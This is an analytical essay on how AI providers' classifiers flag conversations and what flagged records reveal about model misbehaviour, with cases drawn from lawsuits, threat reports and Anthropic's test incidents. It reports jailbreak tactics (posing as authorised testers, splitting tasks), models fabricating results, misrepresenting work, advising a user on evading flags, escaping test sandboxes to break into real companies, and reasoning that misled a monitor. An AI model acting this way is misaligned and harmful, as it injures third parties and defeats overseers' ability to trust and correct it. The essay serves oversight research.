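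A security researcher uses a personal account to ask Claude how a piece of malicious code, found on a client's server, gets past the login page. The chat is very useful for training a classifier, which has to learn to tell defenders from attackers when they ask similar questions. Training the main model on it is dangerous because the chat may describe a flaw that the client hasn't fixed, and the model could repeat it to someone else. Separating the chat from the researcher's user ID doesn't help if the client's name appears in the code. Anthropic's UK terms make users responsible for having the rights to whatever they submit, so the researcher, who had opted out precisely to avoid this, might well have to answer the client's complaint.

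The hardest case is a user who tells Claude she wants to die. She hasn't tried to misuse anything, but the current clause covers chats "flagged for safety review", which could include one flagged out of concern for her. In July 2026 Anthropic added protecting the safety of the user or anyone else to its purposes for using personal data. Real examples matter a great deal for training because people in distress often don't say so directly, and a model that misses the signs can do serious harm. But her chat is also about as private as any text a company could hold. King and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully anonymize such conversations, since the details of a person's life can identify her without her name.

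On its page about sensitive data, Anthropic describes tools that filter or obscure private details as protections for people who allow training. It does not state whether they also apply to a flagged chat from a user who opted out. A fairer rule would allow research on that chat but not training by default, and would require Anthropic to ask the user's permission, weeks later, before training any model on it. Under the current policy, if the user gives one of Claude's answers a thumbs-down, the feedback exception applies as well.

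## How a conversation comes to be flagged

The retention and opt-out exceptions mostly depend on whether a conversation has been flagged, and software usually does the flagging. ChatGPT and Claude have far too many users for staff to read more than a tiny share of the traffic, so reviewers mostly see conversations that software has already selected. The software misses some violations and flags some harmless conversations. Because violations are rare, even a good classifier can be wrong about most of what it flags.

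### From a score to a flag

The first check happens during the conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's classifiers as Claude models prompted or specially trained to detect particular kinds of policy violation. Several can run at once, each detecting one kind of harm. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, one of the tools used for ChatGPT is an internal version of the moderation program that the company offers to developers. It checks prompts, uploaded files and the model's responses.

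A classifier might give a text a score between 0 and 1. The provider chooses a threshold, the score at which it will treat the text as flagged, and can change it at any time. If the threshold for fraud is 0.7, the system flags a novelist's draft of a swindler's letter that scores 0.74 and passes a draft that scores 0.66, although the two might differ by one sentence.

A flag can change the conversation immediately. If a user seems to be trying to produce spam, Anthropic may add instructions to Claude's system prompt, the background text that tells the model how to behave. In a narrow set of cases, the company stops Claude from responding. OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the response, and may prevent the user from sharing the chat.

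Anyone who studies the record later needs to know that Anthropic added instructions, because Claude might have answered differently without them. Otherwise, a researcher could mistake caution caused by the safeguard for the model's own.

For API traffic, both companies may keep scores along with the text, but neither describes what it records about the flag. Storing the classifier version and the threshold in force at the time would be useful, since a score of 0.74 would be hard to interpret a year later without them.

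Some content is flagged without being scored. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) mentions blocklists and hash-matching, in which a program computes a short fingerprint of a file and looks for it in a list of known fingerprints. Anthropic uses hash-matching to find known child-abuse images among uploads. People can also report content, and OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists these reports alongside the company's automated detection.

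### Why most flags can be wrong

Precision is the share of a classifier's flags that are correct. Recall is the share of all violations that it catches. A classifier that flagged every conversation would have perfect recall but very low precision.

Suppose a provider handles a million conversations, and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, violate its policy. Its classifier flags 80% of the violations (its recall) and 0.5% of the harmless conversations (its false-alarm rate). It therefore flags 800 violations and 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless conversations, so only about 14% of the 5,795 flagged conversations are violations.

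Even a tiny false-alarm rate produces many false alarms because there are 999 harmless conversations for every violating one. The table shows how the results for the same million conversations change if the provider moves the threshold or adds a second check, and if violations are more common. All the figures are invented.

| Case | Violations caught | Violations missed | Harmless chats flagged | Precision |
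|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 800 | 200 | 4,995 | 14% |
| Higher threshold (recall 50%, false alarms 0.05%) | 500 | 500 | about 500 | 50% |
| Lower threshold (recall 95%, false alarms 3%) | 950 | 50 | 29,970 | 3% |
| Original classifier, but 1% of chats violate | 8,000 | 2,000 | 4,950 | 62% |
| Second check on the original flags, keeping 90% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones | 720 | 280 | about 250 | 74% |

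The best threshold depends on what the flag does. If it blocks an answer, wrong flags annoy customers, so the provider has good reason to set the threshold high. If it sends the chat to a reviewer, wrong flags waste staff time. At five minutes each, one person would need about twelve working weeks to review the 5,795 flags in the original example. If the flag only extends how long the provider keeps the text, a mistake costs the provider almost nothing, because storage is cheap and the user, not the provider, loses privacy. A provider with a separate threshold for retention would therefore have little reason to set it high. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explains whether it has one.

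False flags also accumulate as an account is used. If they occurred at random, someone with 300 harmless chats would have a 78% chance of at least one at the original rate. In practice they probably cluster around certain subjects, so one user may never have a chat flagged and another may have dozens. Banning people after a single flag would be a bad rule, and banning them after ten would still be hard on anyone whose hobby or job leads to chats that resemble violations.

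### Slower checks across an account

Checks that run after the conversation can use larger models and more context. Anthropic's plan for one of its stricter safety standards combined real-time classifiers that block dangerous uses with more powerful offline classifiers that look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards.

Other checks look for patterns that appear only across multiple conversations. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which uses fake clicks to defraud advertisers. Even a good classifier can't distinguish the two if it scores one request at a time.

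Anthropic had a model summarize each interaction in a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or part of one), covering what the user wanted and any real-world effects. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report assigns a level of harm, which staff use to decide what to review first, and cites particular interactions so that a reviewer can check the conclusion. Reviewers who agreed that a report looked suspicious then read the cited prompts and a random sample of the user's other prompts. The random sample is a sensible precaution because a model that has concluded a user is committing fraud will cite the prompts that look most like fraud.

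Sumers and colleagues had staff compare the summaries of single interactions with the originals. The staff judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. The team also measured the precision and recall of the reports on whole accounts against the reviewers' decisions, but published no figures.

These summaries show what the model did, which a score alone does not. Sumers and colleagues reported that Claude regularly refused tasks that would break the usage policy. The worst real-world misuse they found, excluding known testers, was a limited amount of advertising spam. Anthropic applies the same access rules to the summaries as to the original text. Its retention articles set a two-year period for text and a seven-year period for scores, and it isn't obvious which applies to a summary.

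Account-level checks work less well when many people share an account. An airline's passengers, for example, may all reach Claude through the airline's single API account. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* suggests that business customers assign each user an ID and send it, scrambled, with each request, which lets Anthropic pinpoint violations more precisely. Without these optional IDs, one passenger's attempts at fraud could go unnoticed among thousands of questions about baggage.

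### Review, warnings, bans and reports

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff assess flagged conversations and accounts by looking at the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or escalate the case. A small number of cases receive a more detailed investigation, which uses structured criteria for the level of risk.

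OpenAI's penalties range from a warning to a ban, and it may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. It may give users details of the penalty and the reasons for it, and they can appeal. Anthropic says it warns users and, in severe cases, terminates their accounts. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It may also notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if the system and reviewers detect signs of acute distress.

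A reviewer's decision may be the most useful part of the record, because it shows whether the flag was right. Anthropic's older statement *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* mentions human reviews that both audit the automated systems and decide borderline cases. If reviewers dismiss 86 of every 100 flags, precision is about 14%, provided the reviewers are right and see a representative sample of flags.

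Reviewing flagged conversations can't measure recall, though, because it leaves out the violations that were missed. Sumers and colleagues considered having people read unflagged traffic impractical at this scale and a privacy problem. Anthropic had already tried having a model read it instead.

### What Clio found

Clio is Anthropic's tool for studying how people use Claude without having staff read the conversations. A model summarizes each conversation, and software groups the summaries by topic. *Clio* (2024) describes the tool and how its designers used it to check the safety classifiers. For safety work, Anthropic drops some of Clio's privacy protections, and a small number of authorized staff can trace the results back to accounts.

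The team drew a random sample of Claude.ai conversations, including chats that no classifier had flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each one a concern score from 1 to 5. The team then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its chats that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Claude's concern scores and the classifiers' flag rates agreed fairly well, but they are not interchangeable, since differences in concern account for only about half of the variation in flag rates. Averaging over clusters also hides disagreements about individual chats, so agreement on a single conversation was probably weaker. Because the team treated Claude's concern score as the truth, the comparison could not reveal a blind spot that Claude and the classifiers shared.

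The disagreements are more informative than the correlation. Several groups of harmless chats had high flag rates:

- People asking for help with résumés and job applications, perhaps because these contain so many personal details that they resemble attempts to track someone.
- Programmers with questions close to security or networking.
- Players of the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons, whose descriptions of their characters' weapons and damage looked like violence.
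- People choosing a profile picture.

The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's policy forbids. They flagged 60% of the chats in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Some of the unflagged chats may have been acceptable, so these percentages don't exactly measure recall, the share of violations caught. Claude could still refuse requests that the classifiers missed.

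Because Clio finds patterns across many conversations, it also can't find an isolated case of extreme misuse.

Anthropic has kept both approaches. According to its 2025 description of its safeguards, it used the cluster tool to measure how people use Claude, and the account summaries to look for cyberattacks and misuse of computer control. But neither that description nor the one by Sumers and colleagues repeats the comparison with the classifiers, so the published list of errors dates from 2024, and Anthropic has had two years to fix them. Newer classifiers may well no longer flag a conversation about a paladin, but the list still shows what sort of mistake to expect, because each group of false alarms shares its vocabulary with something the policy forbids.

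### When classifiers disagree

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (May 2026) measured how much language models disagree when they label real chats from WildChat, a public collection of volunteers' conversations with ChatGPT. For each category of harm, the researchers took 200 conversations that probably contained it and 1,000 that probably didn't. Six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI labeled every conversation twice, first with a one-paragraph definition of the category and then with a much more detailed one.

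With the short definitions, the models disagreed on between 2 and 66 of every 1,000 conversations, depending on the model and category. If only 1 conversation in 1,000 is a violation, as in the worked example above, even 2 disagreements per 1,000 could change most of what a provider flags. The researchers deliberately included many suspected violations, so disagreement could be lower in ordinary traffic.

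The detailed definitions reduced disagreement to fewer than 3 in 1,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in one case by a factor of 57. They did this mainly by listing exclusions, such as fiction without a real target, hostility toward the AI itself, and security questions that could serve either attackers or defenders. Fiction and security also caused some of the false alarms that Clio found. The disagreement rate for GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest OpenAI model, was still about ten times as high. That could matter because a provider that checks every message has a strong incentive to use a small model to save money.

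Six models given the same bad definition could agree perfectly and still be wrong. But the experiment is good evidence that much apparent classifier error comes from vagueness in the rule.

*AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) tested three moderation models on 258 dialogues with therapists, rather than on chatbot logs. OpenAI's model marked 2% of the annotated material as unsafe, Google's ShieldGemma 1%, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags fell in its category for specialized advice, which includes medical advice. Without those flags, its rate would have been roughly 3%, close to the others. Each model ran five times on each conversation and the results rarely changed, so variation between runs doesn't explain the gap.

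Switching from OpenAI's model to Llama Guard could therefore raise a provider's count of unsafe conversations fourteenfold.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself (Brenna Owen, *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'*, Canadian Press, 2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

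Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and OpenAI had sent it to human reviewers (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not report it to the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning".

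Taylor Owen and Helen Hayes (2026) wrote in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a McGill University memo, that OpenAI's systems had flagged the conversations several times that June and that employees had debated a referral. British Columbia's government, which sued OpenAI in September, alleges that the company's leadership rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. Survivors who sued the same month allege that OpenAI knew about the planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). O'Leary's account contradicts at least the claim that OpenAI knew of a plan.

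On any of these accounts, the classifier worked as intended, and so did the reviewers who found a violation. The failure came at the second threshold, for telling the police. People apply this threshold, but it involves the same trade-off as a classifier's. Very few people who write about violence to a chatbot go on to kill anyone, so a low threshold would send the police to many who were writing fiction or venting, while a high one will sometimes miss a murderer. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), the law professor Michael Geist argued that companies should be open about how they make these decisions rather than refer more users to the police.

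Some months before the letter, OpenAI had made its reporting criteria more flexible, because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would report the June 2025 account to the police. The old criteria may still have been reasonable, since almost any threshold looks wrong after a case it missed. The change is hard to judge because OpenAI hasn't published how many other accounts the new criteria would catch.

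The ban didn't keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company found her second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the police (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). OpenAI could only do that for text it still had, and its policies set no fixed period for keeping flagged ChatGPT conversations. This is a reasonable argument for long retention, because a provider can apply a stricter standard to old cases only if it has kept them. This applies only to conversations that were flagged at the time.

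OpenAI refused to share Van Rootselaar's chats with the provincial government, according to the attorney general, whom Weichel (2026) quotes in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the company went to court in October to challenge an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents. On 5 December, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported that a California judge had ordered the conversations made public.

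### A flag on the user

In June 2025, OpenAI's reviewers considered whether Van Rootselaar had broken the rules and whether she was dangerous. Both questions were about her, which is natural because usage policies are rules for users and a flag for breaking one is meant to catch misuse.

O'Leary's letter therefore doesn't discuss how ChatGPT replied. Public knowledge of the replies comes largely from *Mother Jones*, which relied on unnamed sources. According to Brenna Owen's summary of its reports, the chatbot praised an ammunition magazine that Van Rootselaar had made on a 3D printer, helped her fix a fault in it, and advised her on how to avoid having her account flagged. The conversation about the ammunition magazine took place in September 2025, three months after the ban. If the reports are right, the user misused the model and the model also misbehaved, and OpenAI needed to see both.

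A misuse flag can still lead a developer to examine the model's part in a conversation. Classifiers at both companies check responses as well as prompts, and Anthropic says its safety team reports harmful outputs to the staff who train Claude. But this mostly works when the response is in a category the policy already forbids. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of real chatbot failures, includes bots that end the conversation while the user still has questions or become aggressive for no reason. A misuse classifier would probably miss those chats.

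## What flagged conversations show about the model

A record that a provider keeps because of what a user did can also be evidence of what its model did. How good the evidence is depends on the kind of misbehavior. Four kinds cover most of what a developer would want to know:

- The model helps with a request that the usage policy forbids.
- The model answers badly when a user is in danger.
- The model takes harmful or unauthorized actions while working as an agent.
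- The model deceives the user or fakes work.

Flags are best at catching forbidden requests, such as one for a fake bank message, and the stored text shows whether the model complied. The evidence is weaker when users hide their purpose. A swindler's request for a polite payment reminder looks the same as a plumber's, so a classifier has no reason to flag it, and it would be hard to call the model's answer a mistake.

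A conversation may not be flagged even when the user is in danger. Moderation programs usually score text for self-harm, so talk of suicide will often raise a flag. But the score measures how worrying the messages are, not the quality of the model's reply. The stored text includes the reply, but judging it may take a clinician and the whole conversation, since a model can give a crisis line's number early on and drop the subject later. Other dangerous conversations contain no alarming words. For example, a man who feels better might ask whether he can stop taking his heart medicine. A wrong answer could kill him, but his question involves no forbidden topic.

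An agent that deletes a customer's database while tidying up files has misbehaved, even though the customer asked for nothing improper. A misuse classifier would flag the conversation only if the agent's actions happened to look like misuse, such as trying to guess a password. If the provider keeps the text, it is strong evidence, because it usually includes the commands the agent ran and their output. It may still not show how much harm the agent did, since that depends partly on the customer's systems, such as whether there was a backup.

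Faked work contains almost nothing that a misuse classifier would flag. For example, a programming agent asked to test some code may reply that all the tests passed when it never ran them. The log can prove this, because it contains no command that would have run a test. An invented court ruling takes more effort to detect, because somebody has to look it up. Concealed doubt may be visible only in the model's reasoning, the working notes that many models write before they answer, and then only if the provider stored those notes.

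### OpenAI's 19 categories

OpenAI grades samples of its models' replies against a list of problems it tracks. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) includes a version of this list with 19 categories. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, and eight concern misalignment, meaning model behavior the developer did not intend, such as lying about the tools the model has used.

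Sheahan and Carroll do not discuss which of the 19 categories would trigger a flag. When each is compared with the usual subjects of a usage policy, the disallowed-content categories overlap with what flagging targets, and the misalignment categories mostly don't. The table sorts the categories into four kinds of misbehavior. Its rates are sums of the rates that Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). The 2026 paper's list has sexual content involving minors where Sheahan and Carroll's has biological risk.

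| Kind of misbehavior | OpenAI's categories | Cases per 100,000 replies | Would a usage-policy flag normally fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with a forbidden request | Harassment, hate, sexual content, violence, violent wrongdoing, non-violent wrongdoing, extremism, biological risk | About 270 | Yes |
| Answering badly when a user is in danger | Self-harm, mental health, emotional reliance | About 40 | Often for self-harm, rarely for the others |
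| Harmful or unauthorized actions | None | Not measured | Only if the actions look like misuse |
| Deceiving the user or faking work | Fabricated facts, misrepresenting work completion, concealed uncertainty, lying about tools, calculator hacking, claiming real-world experiences, confirmation hacking, promising background tasks | About 1,130 | No |

OpenAI's graders label only the model's last reply, while a misuse classifier that covers some of the same subjects may also flag a prompt that the model refused.

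Flagged conversations match the model's bad replies least well when users are in danger. Emotional reliance (32 cases per 100,000 replies) was far more common than bad replies about self-harm (3.7 per 100,000). A lonely user who talks to ChatGPT for four hours a day breaks no rule, and a reply that encourages him to continue may contain no words that a classifier would look for.

Most of the misalignment categories describe ordinary annoyances that can turn serious. A model may promise to keep working in the background when it can't, or write as if it had been to a restaurant it recommends. The "hacking" in two of the names refers to reward hacking, which means finding a trick that earns a good score in training without doing what the trainer wanted. In calculator hacking, GPT-5.1 called its web search tool superficially, as if it were a calculator.

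Fabricated facts (322 per 100,000 replies) and misrepresented work (259) were each more common than any category of disallowed content. Non-violent wrongdoing, which presumably includes help with fraud, occurred 11 times per 100,000 replies.

These counts don't measure severity, because one reply that helps someone make a weapon matters more than a thousand that describe imaginary restaurant visits. A single reply can also fall into several categories, and a model assigned the labels. The figures cover only ChatGPT conversations without attached files, from users who allowed training. Still, they suggest that flags target a minority of the problems.

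OpenAI's list has no category for harmful actions. Sheahan and Carroll mark six misalignment categories as most relevant to agents, but these mostly concern what a model tells the user about its work, such as whether it finished. An agent that deletes the wrong database and honestly reports it would not fit any of them. Williams and colleagues also left out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so their data contain fewer opportunities for such accidents.

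### What threat reports reveal about the model

Developers publish what they find in flagged traffic mainly through threat reports, which describe misuse they have stopped. These reports focus on attackers and discuss the model's own conduct only incidentally. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's investigators pick up suspicious activity from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. They work out what the user was doing and, if possible, who it was, ban the accounts, and use the findings to improve the company's defenses. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) has a chapter for each operation, with names like "Date Bait" and "Fish Food".

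The most common finding is that the model refused. OpenAI (2025) reported in October that its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests". Most of the activity it saw consisted of requests that were harmless in themselves, though the users probably misused the results elsewhere. In one case involving Russian-speaking criminals, OpenAI reported that the model refused direct requests for malicious code, so the operator, who ran several accounts, had it write components instead.

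It's not clear whether that case counts as misbehavior. An honest programmer could ask for many of the same components, and a model that refused them all would be of little use to people who defend computers. The stored text shows what the model wrote, but to judge whether the model should have written it, OpenAI had to look at the accounts together, which the model couldn't do while answering a single request.

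A recorded refusal also doesn't mean that the model stopped anything. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same user asked for help editing status reports on a much wider set of covert operations. If OpenAI had kept only the refused request, the model would appear to have stopped the campaign. The status reports suggest that the refusal was only a small inconvenience to a large organization.

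Neither example includes a rate. "Consistently" could mean 95 times in 100 or 9,999 times in 10,000, a large difference for safety. Outright malicious requests are also the easiest for both the classifier and the model to recognize, so the requests most likely to reach an investigator are probably the ones the model handles best.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude to carry out most of the steps of its break-ins. The attackers got Claude to help with forbidden requests by posing as security professionals doing authorized tests and splitting the work into small tasks that looked routine. Claude also misled the attackers by overstating what it had found and sometimes making things up, including login details that did not work, so they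 had to check its results.

The second finding is more surprising because misuse flags aren't designed to detect it. Anthropic learned that Claude had made up results for spies because it was investigating the spies. Nobody investigates a bookkeeper whose agent makes up figures in the same way, although the fault in the model may be identical. Misuse investigations therefore provide a decent, if accidental, sample of long agent sessions that somebody has read in full. The sample is unusual, though, because few customers ask for break-ins, and a model may well make up more when it is attacking unfamiliar computers than when it is filling in a spreadsheet.

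Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the newest of these reports, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, the cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, of distillation (training another model on Claude's output without permission), involved the more capable Fable or Mythos models.

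The newer models may resist misuse better, but attackers also had less opportunity to use them, because these models came out later and Mythos models went to selected customers. Without the number of accounts or requests for each model, the list of cases isn't enough to tell whether a model is safer or fewer criminals have tried it.

### The Raine complaint

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) is unusual because it describes, message by message, how a classifier allegedly assessed a conversation and how the model replied. No court has ruled on these allegations.

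According to the parents, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never stopped a conversation. Of these messages, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The last image he uploaded, which showed his preparations, scored 0%.

The complaint presents these scores as OpenAI's own records. Since the parents had his chats from his devices, their lawyers could instead have produced the scores by running the text through the moderation tool that OpenAI offers to developers. Stored scores would show what OpenAI's systems detected at the time, while scores from a later run would show only what those systems could detect.

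If OpenAI had sent reviewers every message that scored above 90%, they would have received 23 messages in about five months. With a 50% threshold, they would have received 181. The parents allege that he was sending more than 300 chats a day by April. If that means messages, only about one in a hundred was flagged even at the worst point, and somebody who read just the flagged ones would have missed most of what ChatGPT wrote to him.

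The case centers on ChatGPT's alleged replies. The parents write that it gave their son information about suicide methods, offered to draft a suicide note, and, after he said he wanted someone to stop him, discouraged him from letting his family find out. If the transcripts confirm this, ChatGPT failed a user in danger about as badly as a chatbot can.

The parents also count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT and 213 by their son. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a reply urging someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide, so the count doesn't separate good replies from bad ones.

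OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Claims Journal (2025) summarizes a November 2025 court filing in which the company's lawyers wrote that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. They added that he had reported suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used ChatGPT, and had told it that people around him ignored his cries for help. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) argues that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats, and says the company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

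Both accounts of the replies could be true, since ChatGPT might have recommended help a hundred times and still have written everything the parents quote. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The complaint uses that statement to argue that the company knew about the weakness. The statement also gives developers a reason to keep the whole chat history, because a fault that develops over months won't show in any one flagged message.

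The transcripts should show what ChatGPT wrote, in what order, and how often it directed him to help, but they can't establish what caused his death.

OpenAI also argues, according to PC Gamer, that users must follow its usage policy, which prohibits using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that the company was blaming a boy for using the chatbot "in the very way it was programmed to act". Whatever a court makes of this defense, a usage-policy flag fits such a case awkwardly. If the policy applies, the flags on the boy's messages correctly marked a rule violation, but they don't show whether ChatGPT's replies were acceptable.

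The parents contend that OpenAI's role would have stayed hidden if they had not searched his devices. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment and reported that the court had combined several such cases into one proceeding. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported that the families were still in court in San Francisco on 1 December 2026.

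### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

If the Raines' figures are right, there were hundreds of flags and nobody used them to examine the model. In the cases Anthropic disclosed in 2026, its models did serious harm without anyone raising a flag.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of a total of three real organizations.

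In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository most Python programmers install software from. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used login details stolen from one to get into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

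Nobody had complained about the intrusions, and the two affected organizations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed them. Anthropic found the incidents because a competitor had disclosed incidents of its own and because Anthropic still had the transcripts to search.

The first search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. According to its longer assessment that September, a first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity.

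Flagging user behavior would not have found them, because no user misbehaved. Anthropic's own prompt asked for a break-in, which was legitimate within the exercise, and the fault was in where the model took it. The company had also turned off its usual safeguards, as it normally does in such tests, because the classifiers flag so much of this material.

Anthropic later tested the classifiers it uses to stop customers from misusing Claude for hacking. They flagged all three of the original incidents within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions describe an attack. The company concludes that they would have blocked the sessions. But they would have been nearly useless for discovering the incidents, because they react to the exercise itself. They would presumably have flagged most of the other runs too, and the six that reached real companies would have looked much like the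 rest.

Monitors of the model's conduct did better, though unevenly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an automatic mode in which a classifier checks each action before the agent takes it. This classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards and looks for sabotage and recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the rate rose to about 50%.

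Removing the reasoning doesn't always help. The same monitor caught the research model only because the model had described the harm it was doing. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing, perhaps because the actions alone don't show that anyone was hurt.

Anthropic's staff had a similar difficulty. In July they judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had repeatedly described their surroundings as a simulation. In September the company withdrew that judgment and wrote that it should not have inferred Claude's beliefs from Claude's statements about them. Anthropic now attributes the behavior to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

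The company changed its view after experiments on the stored transcripts. Staff restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its run and altered the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did until the evidence was unmistakable. Experiments like these need the full text of the run and a working copy of the model.

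The text also has to be kept long enough for someone to find the problem. Anthropic found the January incident about seven months after it happened. The incident occurred in the company's own tests, so Anthropic could keep the records as long as it liked. If a customer's agent had done the same thing through the API in January without being flagged, Anthropic's ordinary rule would have required it to delete the conversation by early March at the latest.

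### Finding no flagged cases

Flagged conversations can't show how often a model falsely reports finishing a task, because nothing in a usage policy would lead a classifier to flag conversations for that. In the figures for GPT-5.4, about 26 of every 10,000 replies misrepresented the work done. A developer that searched a year of flagged conversations for such replies would find few or none, whether its model did this constantly or never.

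Finding no misbehavior in flagged conversations is stronger evidence of good behavior when the flag targets the misbehavior in question. If a classifier catches most requests for help with fraud, and reviewers find that the model refused every flagged request, the developer has some reason to trust the model with such requests. The strength of this evidence depends on the classifier's recall, which the developer can't measure from flagged conversations.

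One flagged case of the model doing something wrong proves that it can happen, and may be enough to justify a fix. If no such cases turn up, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely they were to be flagged. When Anthropic began its review on 23 July 2026, it knew of no case in which Claude had broken into a real company during a test, although its files already contained transcripts of seven such runs.

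## How selection by flag distorts estimates and what corrects them

Developers usually want to know the prevalence of a given misbehavior, meaning the share of all their model's conversations in which it occurs. Flagged conversations are a poor guide to prevalence because a classifier picked them for being unusual. A developer can still get a decent estimate if it also checks a few thousand ordinary conversations before deleting them.

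### What flags leave unknown

Every conversation is either flagged or unflagged, so prevalence has two parts:

prevalence = (rate among flagged × flagged share) + (rate among unflagged × unflagged share)

Suppose a classifier flags 0.5% of a provider's conversations, and reviewers find that the model misbehaved in 20% of the flagged ones. Those cases make up 0.1% of all conversations. If the provider has deleted the unflagged conversations, the model could have misbehaved in none or all of them, so the overall rate of misbehavior could be anywhere from 0.1% to 99.6%.

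A rate as high as the 99.6% ceiling is implausible, since users would have noticed, but lowering the ceiling requires an assumption. If the misbehavior is helping with fraud and the classifier looks for fraud, the rate is very likely lower among conversations it didn't flag than among those it did. With that assumption, the ceiling falls to 20%, which is still 200 times the floor. If the misbehavior is faked work, which misuse classifiers don't look for, there is no basis for the assumption.

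Reading more flagged conversations doesn't help. It gives a more exact figure for the floor and leaves the ceiling where it was.

### Adding a random audit sample

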